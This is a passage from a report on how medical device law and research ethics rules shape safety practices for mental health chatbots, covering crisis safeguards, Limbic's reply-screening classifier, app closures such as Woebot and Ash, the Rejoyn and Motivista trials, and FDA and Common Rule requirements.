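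One of the four options the group considered is for the maker to leave out the questions about self-harm, which removes the duty to respond to the answers. That could be negligent if the chatbot serves people with a raised risk of suicide, such as stroke survivors. It might be acceptable in a research project, but probably not once a hospital recommends the chatbot. Leaving out the questions also removes the data that a study of suicidality would need.

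The chatbot can instead alert a clinician automatically. An alert directly supports a clinical decision, so the chatbot would probably be in class IIb. Adding this one safety feature to a chatbot that only collected answers for a registry would move it from not being a device to being in the second-highest class. Alerts also take away a patient's choice about whether to seek help, although the chatbot could ask for consent first. And they may distort the answers, since some patients might exaggerate to get seen sooner and others might hide suicidal thoughts for fear of what would follow.

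A chatbot that counsels people through a crisis by itself could be in class III, because its mistakes could lead to a death.

The remaining option is to show a standard message with a crisis line number, which generally does not make a chatbot a device. The software gives general information, and the person decides whether to call. It does not assess how much danger they are in or recommend anything specific to them. For the same reason, a chatbot can usually advise people to see a doctor without becoming a device. It becomes a device when it systematically evaluates what a user has told it and recommends a course of action for that person.

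Makers can therefore respond to a disclosure easily and lawfully by displaying a phone number, which weakens the claim that device law discourages safeguards in general. The law does discourage safeguards that would also produce evidence, at least for makers who want to stay outside the rules. A clinician who receives an alert can find out what happened to the patient, but a company that only displays a phone number does not learn what happened to the user.

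The crisis-line solution is also less certain for a chatbot that holds open conversations. A questionnaire has a fixed item that can trigger the message, whereas a chatbot must work out from free text who may be at risk. The MHRA counts assessing risk and flagging users as clinical tasks, and it treats software that predicts a crisis as having a clinical target. Two of its examples show that adding a safeguard can bring a product closer to regulation. A peer-support forum that publishes posts without screening them has low functionality. If an algorithm screens each post and holds the riskier ones for a human coach to check, the forum has high functionality, and it becomes a device if it also has a medical purpose.

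This matters less for chatbots that run on language models, because the MHRA already rates their functionality as high. The risk for their makers is that screening for suicidal users could suggest a medical purpose.

### Limbic's filter

A company that has accepted device status no longer has this reason to avoid safeguards. Limbic makes therapy software for health services and sells its US product through an FDA pilot. The product delivers CBT by phone under clinical supervision. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device makers, describes how the system works, drawing on a paper Limbic published in *Nature Medicine*.

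Limbic surrounds a general-purpose language model with its own checks. Before a patient's message reaches the model, other software screens it for signs of suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others. If the software finds any, it passes the patient to a human. Otherwise it estimates the patient's state of mind and writes a tightly constrained prompt for the model. The model drafts a reply, and further checks run before the patient hears it.

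One of these checks is a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It screens draft replies for potential harm to the patient and for breaches of medical device regulations. Innolitics gives no example of a breach, but a likely one would be a reply that diagnoses a condition or changes the dose of a drug, if Limbic has declared CBT as the product's only purpose.

Limbic evaluated the classifier on 1,400 examples, and it scored 0.73 on a measure called F1. F1 combines two proportions, the share of bad replies that the classifier catches (recall, R) and the share of its warnings that are correct (precision, P):

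F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A classifier that scores 0.73 could miss 27 of every 100 bad replies, with 27% of its warnings being false alarms. A classifier with the same score could instead miss 10 of every 100 bad replies, with about 39% of its warnings being false alarms. The score does not distinguish between these cases, or between harmful replies and unlawful ones.

Limbic's filter is direct evidence that device law affects how a chatbot talks. The law gave the company a reason to build and test a detector for bad replies, but a reply can breach the rules without hurting anyone. For example, telling a patient that their symptoms sound like bipolar disorder might go beyond the product's declared purpose but also persuade them to see a psychiatrist.

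### What device status costs

Woebot Health closed its therapy chatbot in mid-2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements, according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), published by the health news site STAT. Woebot reportedly chose its replies by fixed rules. Marsfeldt and colleagues point out that makers can review all the replies of a rule-based chatbot in advance, but not those of a language model. A chatbot built on a language model would therefore probably cost more to validate.

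The cost also continues after launch. A maker of class I software in the EU can usually add a feature by updating its own documentation. From class IIa upwards, a substantial change typically requires another outside review and more clinical evidence. This is a heavy burden for a product whose underlying language model may change several times a year. American makers cannot reliably estimate the cost because the FDA has not decided what evidence it wants. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the agency to require at least two randomised controlled trials for each psychotherapy chatbot, according to its newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills.

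Device status also has commercial benefits. A maker can claim to treat an illness, clinicians are more likely to trust the product, and hospitals can build it into their care. One Mind's *Limbic* (2026), a profile by a mental health charity, reports that Limbic's software has supported more than 600,000 patients and that the company has seven peer-reviewed studies. It also calls Limbic's chatbot the only one for mental health with Class II device status. That status must come from outside the United States, because the FDA has authorised no mental health chatbot. Limbic sells to health services, which want evidence, while an app that earns its money from individual subscribers gains less from device status.

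Other closures had little to do with device law. Joe Braidwood, who shut down the therapy app Yara AI in 2025, told Fortune (2025) that an Illinois law banning AI therapy had made it harder to raise money. OpenAI's statement that more than a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT finally convinced him to close the app. According to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025), the company also cited the blurred line between care and wellness.

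### Why Ash left the United Kingdom

Ash is the most prominent case of a chatbot leaving a market over device rules. Slingshot AI launched it in the UK as a well-being app in July 2025. In January 2026 the company told British users that it was withdrawing the app because of concerns that it broke regulations (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*). Its chief executive wrote to users that "there isn't a clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours".

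Megan Coder, a board member of the Society for Digital Mental Health, described the case in 2026 as a result of ambiguous rules rather than a safety failure. She said Slingshot had spent months talking to regulators before it withdrew. Her account is sympathetic to Slingshot and relies partly on the company's own figures.

The MHRA does not appear to have said anything publicly about Ash. It may have told Slingshot that the app was a medical device, or Slingshot may have reached that conclusion by itself. Under the agency's published guidance, Ash's status would have depended on its purpose. Slingshot said on its website that Ash was not designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders, but in Britain a disclaimer alone does not determine whether an app is a medical device. Slingshot had trained Ash in several kinds of psychotherapy, including CBT, which could have made it more likely to count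 as one.

The chief executive's complaint is therefore only partly convincing. Britain has a pathway for a chatbot like Ash to become a medical device, but no dependable way for it to remain a well-being product. Slingshot is not alone in finding the rules unclear, though. BACP, the professional body for British counsellors, told the MHRA in a consultation response that the current arrangements provide too little clarity and too few safeguards, particularly in mental health.

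In principle, Slingshot could have treated Ash as a class I device and self-certified it, but the stricter EU rules in Northern Ireland would probably have kept it from selling the app through UK app stores on that basis. Slingshot has not said publicly whether this influenced its decision to withdraw the app. Ten months after the withdrawal, the MHRA announced a regulatory sandbox for such products in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026).

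### What makers measure anyway

Ash's withdrawal shows that device rules can remove a chatbot from a market, but it does not show that they stopped Slingshot from measuring symptoms. Two months earlier, the company had released a study of about 300 users that measured depression and anxiety. STAT covered the study in *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud* (Aguilar, 2025). According to Aguilar, companies do such studies because they still have to convince critics that their chatbots are safe and effective. Investors and customers may want the same reassurance.

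The incentive is easier to see in how Slingshot AI presented its results. In slides for the FDA's advisers in November 2025, the company reported that 72% of users in a ten-week study were less lonely, 75% felt more connected to other people, and half went out one more time each week. The slides don't mention depression or anxiety. On the App Store, the company says that 91% of regular users met or made progress towards their own goals, and that they gained about one more meaningful relationship on average. A wellness company can advertise these results without mentioning a disease. Slingshot may also have chosen these results because it thinks its customers care more about relationships than questionnaire scores.

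None of these figures describes harm. Makers could just as easily publish the share of users who became lonelier or stopped seeing friends, and that would not be a medical claim either. Ordinary commercial caution can explain why they haven't, but device law can't.

Ash also had crisis safeguards while Slingshot was marketing it as a wellness product. The company said the app monitored conversations for high-risk messages and directed users to human crisis services. In one of Slingshot's slides, a user writes that they have lost their job and their partner and asks for the tallest building in Chicago. Ash asks whether the user is safe, while an unnamed general-purpose chatbot names the building. Slingshot chose the example, so it shows that Ash could respond this way but not how often it did.

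Developers of general-purpose chatbots have also addressed harm, even though their products aren't regulated as devices. OpenAI worked with clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress and published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious mental health problems. Publishing them carried some legal risk, because a company's knowledge of such users can be evidence of its product's intended use.

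No maker is publicly known to have dropped a questionnaire or cancelled a study to avoid device status. Some may have done so, since they have clear reasons to, but the proof would be in internal documents that outsiders rarely see. Founders have spoken openly about leaving a market because of regulation, partly because it makes them look good, but few would admit choosing not to find out whether their product was harming people.

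### The streetlight argument

Makers of therapy chatbots complain that the rules burden them but not the makers of general-purpose chatbots, which far more people use. Coder argues that makers of purpose-built tools pay for clinical validation and safety tests and may still have to withdraw over unclear guidance, while general-purpose chatbots face no meaningful enforcement. Slingshot has made the same complaint about the Illinois law. Fortune (2025) reported in October that people in the state who download its app Ash see a message saying that Illinois has banned apps like it "while leaving unregulated chatbots it intended to regulate free to cause harm". Mario Treto Jr., who heads the state's licensing department, said the law was meant to ensure that only licensed therapists provide therapy.

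Nicholas Jacobson described a "streetlight effect" in *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, his November 2025 presentation to the FDA's advisers. The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. The FDA examines the companies that apply to it, so it learns about their products and much less about the general-purpose chatbots that many patients use. Jacobson said this penalises developers who are open about their clinical aims and gives others an incentive never to make a clinical claim, so they can act as the country's largest mental health providers with no regulatory obligations. He proposed that the FDA review organisations instead of individual products, because products change too fast for product reviews to keep up. Jacobson led the development of Therabot, a generative-AI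 therapy chatbot, so he would benefit from such a change.

He is right about the evidence that regulators collect. Only device makers have to report serious incidents, and the MHRA has added AI therapy chatbots to the examples in its reporting guidance for them. But families, lawyers and journalists have found cases involving chatbots that are not devices, without a regulator's help. Coder lists four lawsuits over the suicides of young people, all against Character Technologies or OpenAI. Lawsuits can't show how common such deaths are, though, or how many the chatbots caused.

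Coder also suggests that a company is often protected from liability if it doesn't market its chatbot as a clinical tool. That protection has limits, since Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle one of the four suits. The prospect of more lawsuits gives developers of general-purpose chatbots a reason to add safeguards, and perhaps also to avoid creating records that a court could use against them.

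Device law also affects developers of general-purpose chatbots. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses people's own medical records to explain test results and help them prepare for appointments. OpenAI says the product does not diagnose or screen for symptoms, but *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that such a statement is not enough to avoid FDA regulation. *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026) reports that OpenAI held the product back from the UK and the EU while it worked on compliance. ChatGPT itself remained available in both. After Ash closed, a person in Britain who felt depressed could use neither Ash nor ChatGPT Health, but could still describe the same symptoms to the ordinary chatbot. Some of Ash's former users reported doing this in the survey *Generic AI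 or Nothing*.

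## What has the approval of digital therapeutics taught us about harm?

Some makers of mental health software have accepted regulation as medical devices and asked the FDA for permission to sell their products as treatments. Their applications have produced the most careful publicly available safety data on software for psychiatric patients. None of these products is a chatbot, so the data are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

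### How a new app inherits an old list of risks

In 2017 Pear Therapeutics took reSET, its app for substance use disorder, through the De Novo route. On this route the FDA identifies the risks of a new type of product and decides whether rules could reduce them enough. If so, it authorises the product and writes a regulation that includes special controls every later product of that type must meet. The regulation for reSET, 21 CFR 882.5801, covers computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders.

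Later makers can use the 510(k) route, a narrower review in which the FDA asks whether the new product has the same intended use as an authorised one and whether the differences between them raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. Otsuka compared Rejoyn with reSET, and Click Therapeutics then compared Motivista, an app for schizophrenia, with Rejoyn. The regulation went from covering addiction to covering schizophrenia in two steps. The special controls required each company to run its own trial, but they are still based on the risks the FDA identified for reSET.

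The slides that Scott showed the FDA's advisers in November 2025 list three risks of digital therapeutics: the treatment doesn't work and the patient gets worse, the software fails and delays access to treatment, or someone uses the app wrongly. The special controls include labels, which must warn that the app is not a standalone therapy and does not replace the patient's medication, according to FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders*.

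All three risks are ways an app could fail to help, not ways it could hurt people through what it tells them. That was reasonable for reSET because Pear wrote its 62 lessons in advance, so a reviewer could read them all. When the FDA later wrote a regulation for digital treatments of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), it added harms from the treatment itself, including frustration, headache, seizures, poor sleep and "screen addiction". Of the risks in either regulation, "screen addiction" is the closest to dependence on a chatbot.

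Scott's slides list different hazards for generative AI. The software might miss a crisis, mistake a physical illness for a psychiatric one, or give wrong or invented therapeutic advice. The slides suggest an escalation plan and automatic detection of emergencies for the first hazard, but list only a question mark under risk controls for the other two. A chatbot maker could not simply adopt reSET's list. The warning about standalone therapy would be another obstacle, because the chatbot in the FDA's hypothetical case is a standalone treatment for people who are not in therapy.

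### Two trials

Rejoyn and Motivista are useful to compare because Click helped develop both and tested them in similar ways. The protocol for Mirai, the Rejoyn trial discussed earlier in connection with rare harms, gives the full list of who could not take part (Rothman, Slomkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152) as an Adjunct*).

The FDA (2026) cleared Motivista, an app that treats negative symptoms, on 30 July. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reported the decision to psychiatrists in October. Negative symptoms are losses, such as a lack of motivation or pleasure, unlike positive symptoms such as hallucinations and delusions. Patients use the app for 16 weeks alongside antipsychotic medication and work through 44 lessons and 17 goals. The app's trial was named CONVOKE.

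| | Rejoyn (Mirai) | Motivista (CONVOKE) |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,034 | 1,205 |
| People randomised | 386 | 457 |
| Control | Sham app with a memory task using shapes | App with lessons about schizophrenia and check-ins |
| Length | 6 weeks of treatment, 4 of follow-up | 16 weeks of treatment, up to 4 of follow-up |
| Main exclusions | Significant suicidal thoughts in the past year or suicidal behaviour in the past two; psychotherapy in the past 90 days; any history of psychotic or bipolar disorder; any personality disorder; current panic disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder | Suicidal thoughts with a method or intent in the past 3 months or suicidal behaviour in the past 6; psychotherapy in the past 13 weeks; prominent positive symptoms; a current depressive or manic episode; moderate or severe substance use disorder; recent hospital treatment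 for schizophrenia or unstable housing |
| Advantage over control | 1.8 points on a 60-point depression scale (p = 0.057) | 2.6 points on a scale of motivation and pleasure (p = 0.0003) |
| Adverse events that investigators linked to the treatment app | None | Two psychotic episodes in one person |
| Suicidal thoughts or behaviour | 6 of 187, against 9 of 186 with the control | 7 of 228, against 4 of 231 with the control |

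The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the two apps worked equally well. Otsuka had set its threshold at 0.049, so Mirai narrowly missed its main target. That analysis covered people who had used their app at least once and had at least one later depression score. A second analysis, which included everyone randomised and estimated the missing scores, found a difference of 2.1 points, with a p-value of 0.021.

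The makers write these summaries, and the FDA publishes them with its clearance letters. Otsuka bases its case for clearance on the balance of benefit and risk. Because the benefit is so small, that case depends on the risk being close to zero, and the Mirai trial was too small to show this for rare harms. Otsuka reports one serious adverse event, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain during the follow-up weeks, but doesn't state which app the person had used. Investigators judged the event unrelated to Rejoyn.

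We can conclude little about suicidality from these trials. It was less common with the treatment app than with the control in Mirai, and more common in CONVOKE. Click fairly describes the rate in CONVOKE as very low in both groups, but a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in Motivista's favour to 4.1 points against it. Combining the trials is crude because they defined suicidality differently, but the totals are 13 of 415 people with a treatment app and 13 of 417 with a control. Those totals are still compatible with up to about 2.4 extra cases for every 100 app users.

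Both trials also excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour of the kinds listed above. About 3% of participants reported some anyway within a few months, while in regular contact with a research team. The rate is probably higher among people who talk to a chatbot about depression without any screening.

The psychotic episodes in CONVOKE happened to a 37-year-old man taking risperidone. One lasted two days and involved a visit to an emergency department, and the other passed within a day. His doctors temporarily raised his dose, and he kept using the app. The investigator judged the episodes possibly related to Motivista, only because they happened while he was using it. Click judged them unrelated and attributed them to the normal course of his illness. One patient's case can't settle whether the app contributed. But because Click wrote the lessons, an investigator could look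 up which ones he had done, whereas after a similar episode in a chatbot user, the investigator would need the transcript to know what the chatbot had said.

How a trial collects adverse events can also affect how many it records. Mirai's staff asked about them by phone or video. CONVOKE's participants reported them when in contact with the research team, and only 7.9% of the Motivista group reported any in 16 weeks, including colds. That seems low for people with an average age of 46 and a long-standing serious illness, so some events may have gone unreported. The suicidality counts are probably more reliable, because the team assessed suicidality at set visits with a standard scale.

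Trials can also miss harm to people who stop using an app. In CONVOKE, 31 people in the Motivista group and 26 in the control group had no later score on the main scale. Only 119 of the 227 people assigned to Motivista completed the treatment broadly as planned, compared with 152 of 230 in the control group. Click estimated the missing scores in several ways, and the benefit remained. This supports the efficacy finding but doesn't show why people left, and people are likely to stop using an app that upsets them.

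### What fixed lessons can reveal about conversation

Some of this carries over to chatbots. Researchers planning a chatbot trial now have a rough background rate of suicidality among screened outpatients, which they can use to work out how many people to recruit. The trials also show that a company can ask people with schizophrenia to use an app nearly every day for 16 weeks and keep most of them taking part until the end. *App May Help Reduce Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that 70% of the Motivista group were still active in week 15.

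Harm from the habit of using an app is harder to judge, because CONVOKE compared Motivista's lessons with other lessons in another app. People in the control group opened their app on 80 of the 112 days, and people in the Motivista group opened theirs on 69. If daily app use worsened people's sleep or kept them from their friends, it would have done so in both groups, and the comparison would not have shown it. Heavy use of chatbots is itself suspected of causing harm, and a trial with this design could miss that harm entirely.

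What we learn about the safety of a digital therapeutic's content is the part that applies least to chatbots. All 228 people who used Motivista worked from the same material. Users of a language model each get a different conversation, and a reply that turns up once in 10,000 conversations might never appear in a trial. Another feared harm is a loop in which a chatbot confirms a delusional suspicion and the user returns with a firmer one. Motivista's lessons can't create this loop, because it requires replies that depend on what the user has just written. Motivista's safety record among people with schizophrenia is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT is safe for them.

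According to its labels, Rejoyn does not monitor symptoms and cannot alert the doctor who prescribed it, so a patient who becomes suicidal has to tell a person. Otsuka did not build the app to receive disclosures of suicidal thoughts, so it has little opportunity to mishandle them, and the Mirai trial also contains no evidence on how well software responds to them.

### Woebot

Woebot might have filled part of this gap, since its conversations, reportedly rule-based, fall somewhere between Rejoyn's lessons and a language model's conversations. Its best-known trial, which Kathleen Kara Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile published in 2017, randomly assigned 70 young adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety to two weeks with Woebot or to an e-book about depression. Depression scores fell more with Woebot. But Darcy had founded the company, participants knew which one they had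 received, and only 34 people were assigned to Woebot. Even if none of them had been harmed, the true rate of harm could have been as high as 8%.

In 2021 the FDA gave a Woebot product for postpartum depression its Breakthrough designation, which gives the maker more advice and a faster review but does not relax the standard for authorisation. Click Therapeutics (2024) announced the same designation for the product later named Motivista, which was cleared two and a half years later. Woebot never obtained clearance, and it closed its chatbot on 30 June 2025.

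Darcy's explanation to STAT included both the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements and the arrival of large language models, which the agency had not worked out how to regulate. How much each of these mattered is open to dispute. Scripted software, at least, could meet the requirements, since the FDA authorised another company's app, MamaLift Plus, for postpartum depression. But Pear had three authorised apps when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, which suggests that getting insurers to pay was as hard as getting authorised. At the November 2025 meeting, Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US government research agency, said that insurers and other payers worried that people soon stop using most digital tools. He also said that standalone conversational products had no coverage yet.

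Language models may have hurt Woebot in two ways. The company would have faced unsettled requirements if it had rebuilt its chatbot around one, and keeping its scripts would have meant competing with ChatGPT, which talks more fluently and is free to try. Darcy's account isn't enough to separate these effects from the cost of the FDA's requirements.

Woebot closed without an FDA authorisation, so the FDA published no safety summary for it. Apart from the papers that Woebot's researchers chose to publish, what the company learned about harm from scripted conversation stayed private.

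### The advisers' answer for a chatbot

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's advisory committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot for major depression, and most of its advice was about how a trial like Mirai would have to change.

Comparison groups were the most difficult issue. John Torous, a member of the committee, was concerned that many studies of digital tools compare them with a waiting list or another inactive control. People on a waiting list know that they have received nothing, which tends to make the product look more effective than it is. Caroline Pearson, whose institute reviews digital health products for insurers and employers, agreed and said that the tools help most when people have no other care. The FDA's published minutes record support for "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls" but include no specific suggestions from Torous or anyone else.

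Each candidate comparator would answer a different question about harm. A waiting list could show whether patients do worse with the chatbot than with nothing, unless those waiting use ChatGPT in the meantime. A sham chatbot would control for attention, but any harm that comes from conversing with software would appear in both groups. Comparing the device with a general-purpose chatbot would show whether it is safer than what many patients already use, but not whether either is safe. For a chatbot that people could buy without a prescription, FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records a suggestion that the autonomous version should perform as well as one with human involvement. That comparison would measure the effect of removing the clinician.

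Blinding is also difficult. In the Mirai trial, a participant who mentioned having trouble reading the emotions on faces would have revealed to staff which app they had. Otsuka therefore used independent raters for the main outcome and did not tell participants what the trial was meant to show. Participants in a chatbot trial could reveal their assignment in far more ways, and anyone who has used ChatGPT could probably recognise a deliberately weak imitation used as the control.

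Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, proposed testing chatbots in stages. A small study would first show that the chatbot can safely affect its target. Larger trials would follow, in which people monitor safety and experts check that the conversations still follow the intended therapy. Any new therapeutic strategy the chatbot developed along the way would need its own trial. She also described stepped-wedge designs, in which groups start using a product one after another, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group.

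Besides depression scores, the committee wanted outcomes to include everyday functioning, patients' own reports and the false-negative rate for safety events, which is the share of real crises that the software misses. Measuring that rate would be new for this type of device, and expensive. Suppose participants in Mirai had used a chatbot, and it had caught all 15 who reported suicidality. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would require it to catch 299 crises out of 299. At Mirai's rate of about 4%, that would take about 7,400 users, even if everyone who became suicidal told the chatbot. Makers would need simulated crises to make up the number, and two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a method that uses invented patients in a laboratory. They wanted the FDA to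 require an interface through which independent researchers could run such tests.

The committee advised continuing to collect the same data after authorisation as in the trial, and watching for overuse, unintended uses and changes in performance. Prescribers should be able to see how a patient is using the device, and both patients and clinicians need a clear way to report problems. Existing rules produce little of this information. For apps like reSET, the FDA's database contains one recall, by Pear in 2021, and the two adverse event reports.

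Speakers disagreed about whether monitoring can work for a product that keeps changing. Zuckerman thought it nearly impossible to evaluate such a system, especially for an agency short of staff. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen wanted makers to analyse drift before authorisation, because he thought the FDA too often approves first and looks for problems later. Jacobson wanted developers to run the tests continuously and the FDA to audit their methods. The agency already has a partial tool, the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes so that it need not apply again for each one. The FDA says it would look at the limits on automatic updates, how the maker tracks performance and whether users are told about changes. It discusses the wider question in an August 2026 discussion paper but does not settle it.

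The committee wanted much stricter requirements for children and adolescents, which in this discussion meant everyone up to age 21. It asked for large, well-controlled trials with child mental health specialists, separate designs for different ages, limits on screen time, and data sent back to the prescriber. Members were strongly uncomfortable with any use by minors without a prescription.

Less than nine months later, the FDA cleared Motivista for patients aged 18 and over, on a trial with four participants aged 18 to 21. Click argued that schizophrenia follows the same course and responds to treatment in the same way at 20 as in older adults, and noted that none of the four had a device-related adverse event or suicidal thoughts. The argument about the disease has some force for an app with fixed lessons and a supervising clinician. The safety data add almost nothing, since no events in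 four people is compatible with a true rate as high as about 50%. The same case would be much weaker for a chatbot, because the committee worried as much about how young people relate to the software as about how their illness develops.

### Whom the evidence covers

Otsuka and Click screened 2,239 people for the two trials and enrolled 843. The trials give good evidence on whether each app helps a few hundred carefully chosen patients, but very little on the people device law never required anyone to study. Mirai's participants were 86% women, and none was older than 64. Psychiatric News notes that nobody knows how Motivista would work for people who have just received a diagnosis, are starting a new medication or lack stable housing. The committee asked chatbot makers to keep exclusions to a minimum. That would help, but researchers who admit people at high risk also have to be ready to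 look after them.

Even the patients who did take part differ from today's chatbot users. Mirai required them to stop using any other app for their mental health, and its main data collection ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

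## When does a chatbot study need a device permit or an ethics review?

Researchers can look for harm without waiting for a device maker. In the United States, the permission they need depends on two separate sets of rules. The FDA's rules apply based on what a study tests, while the Common Rule applies mainly based on who funds the study or where it takes place. A study can fall under one, both or neither.

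### The FDA's rules for testing devices

The FDA's rules on informed consent (Part 50), IRBs (Part 56) and investigational devices (Part 812) apply to clinical investigations of devices, regardless of who funds the research. eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, the government's online text of Part 812, defines an investigation as research on one or more people to determine whether a device is safe or effective. A start-up running a self-funded trial with a single patient therefore has to comply.

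A study's purpose can turn a product into a device. ChatGPT is not normally a device when someone uses it at home. But if a psychologist assigns it to depressed patients to see whether it relieves their depression, that gives it a medical purpose, and an IRB would probably treat it as a device for that study. The psychologist would then have duties to the FDA that OpenAI doesn't have.

The sponsor of a study, meaning the person or company that initiates it, generally has to apply for an IDE only if the unauthorised device being studied poses a significant risk. A device meets that definition if it has a potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare. The definition names implants, devices that sustain life, and devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, but it also covers any other device with that potential. A chatbot therefore meets it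 if the chatbot could seriously harm someone in the study.

According to Stanford University's *Medical Devices*, the sponsor first decides whether the study poses a significant risk, and should consider how the study will use the device, not just the device itself. UCSF's *Investigational Devices* explains that the institutional review board (IRB) must then review that decision unless the FDA has already made one. If the IRB finds a significant risk, the study cannot start without an investigational device exemption (IDE). The FDA can overrule both the sponsor and the IRB.

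The same therapy chatbot could therefore count as significant risk in one study and nonsignificant risk in another. A sponsor could reasonably call a study nonsignificant risk if it enrols people with mild depression, excludes anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, and has a clinician read every transcript within hours. If the study instead enrolled people who had recently attempted suicide and left them alone with the chatbot at night, an IRB would probably disagree. Sponsors who want to avoid applying to the FDA thus have a reason to exclude the people most likely to come to harm.

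The sponsor of a nonsignificant-risk study doesn't need to apply to the FDA for an IDE. The regulation treats the study as if it already had an approved one, provided the sponsor labels the product as investigational, obtains IRB approval and informed consent, monitors the study, and keeps certain records. Stanford warns against confusing nonsignificant risk with minimal risk, which means a risk no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. A study that needs no permit can still pose enough risk to require review at a meeting of the full IRB.

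Even under these lighter rules, the sponsor must report unanticipated adverse device effects, which are serious harms that the study plan didn't predict in kind, severity or frequency. A first psychotic episode in a chatbot trial could qualify if the plan hadn't listed it. These safety reports go to the FDA and the IRBs, not to the public. A professor who designs and runs the trial has a sponsor's duties as well as an investigator's, which is a lot of work for a psychology department that has never tested a device.

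A significant-risk application is longer and includes reports of earlier studies, a risk analysis, a description of how the sponsor makes the device, and the consent forms. The FDA generally has 30 days to respond. It can waive requirements it finds unnecessary to protect participants, and its current pilot for digital health products relaxes the IDE rules for some companies.

Part 812 exempts studies of devices that the FDA has cleared through the 510(k) route, as long as people use them as the label describes. Under this exemption, Otsuka could enrol 10,000 patients in a study of Rejoyn without an IDE, although it would still need IRB approval and the patients' consent.

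Another exemption covers tests of consumer preference and of modifications to a device, provided they put nobody at risk and aren't meant to determine safety or effectiveness. The maker of an authorised therapy app could therefore ask users which of two voices they prefer without complying with Part 812. But if it also compared how many users of each voice developed suicidal thoughts, it would be studying safety and would probably lose the exemption.

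The regulation also bars sponsors from promoting an investigational device, claiming it is safe or effective for the use under study, or charging more for it than it costs them. A company that already sells a wellness chatbot could probably keep selling it during a depression trial, but could not mention depression in its advertising.

### The Common Rule and the gap beside it

Institutions can choose to apply the Common Rule to all their research, not just federally funded studies, as GBMC, a Maryland hospital system, notes in its policy. Many universities do something similar, so a psychologist there usually has to consult the IRB even about a study with no funding.

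The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two versions of its chatbot can argue that this isn't research because it only wants to know which one to release.

A private company that tests a wellness chatbot on its own users may therefore fall under neither system. The FDA's rules don't apply because the chatbot is not a device, and the Common Rule doesn't apply without federal money. *Exploring Ethics*, a 2025 paper on digital health companies, confirms that the law does not always require IRB approval for company-led research. Peer-reviewed journals usually do, so a company that hopes to publish has a reason to pay a commercial IRB, whereas one that keeps its results private does not. Keeping results private also makes the test look less like a contribution to general knowledge, so a company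 that shares less has fewer duties.

A few states partly close this gap. Since October 2002, Maryland has applied the federal rules to all research in the state, whoever funds it. According to the Maryland Attorney General, the law also lets anyone request an IRB's minutes and lets the state ask a court to stop unlawful research.

The *Human Research* chapter of the Code of Virginia also covers private firms. A committee must approve a study, and participants must normally give written consent before a witness. The chapter does not apply to studies that the federal rules exempt, but it cites those exemptions by a section number that predates the Common Rule's last major revision. That revision moved the exemptions and added one for benign behavioural interventions, so it is unclear whether a company in Virginia could rely on the new one.

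New York requires private institutions that conduct human research to set up a review committee, according to Justia's *Human Research Review Committees* (2020). The definition of human research in the New York State Senate's *Section 2441 Definitions* covers physical or psychological intervention "upon the body of the subject", so it is arguable whether a text conversation with a chatbot counts. The definition excludes epidemiological investigations, which probably include most studies that only observe chatbot users. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2445*, the state's rules also don't apply to research that is subject to federal rules and complies with them.

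These laws predate chatbots built on language models, and no state appears to have enforced one against a chatbot company. But a company that tests its product nationwide will have users in all three states.

### Is an emotional conversation "benign"?

The Common Rule exemption that best fits chatbot experiments is for benign behavioural interventions. Participants must be adults who agree in advance to take part. Researchers may collect data only through spoken or written answers, data that participants enter, or observation and recording. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The examples in the Social Security Administration's version of the rule are playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room,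 and dividing a small sum of money with someone else.

The exemption also has a privacy condition. Either the researchers record the answers without identifying anyone, or a leak of the answers could not reasonably damage a participant's legal position, finances, job or reputation. If neither is true, the study can still be exempt after a limited IRB review, which focuses on privacy, according to USAMRDC's *Exemptions 45 CFR 46 104*, an army research command's copy of the rule. Studies of conversations about mental health would often need this review.

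The US health department (HHS, 2017) published guidance in which an advisory committee on research ethics explained how it reads these conditions. The committee recommends that the intervention last from a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day, although researchers may collect data for longer. If they can't separate the intervention from the data collection, both should fit within the day. In one of the committee's examples, nursing home staff play music every night for two weeks to residents who have agreed to it. The committee considers this benign but not brief, so the study is not exempt.

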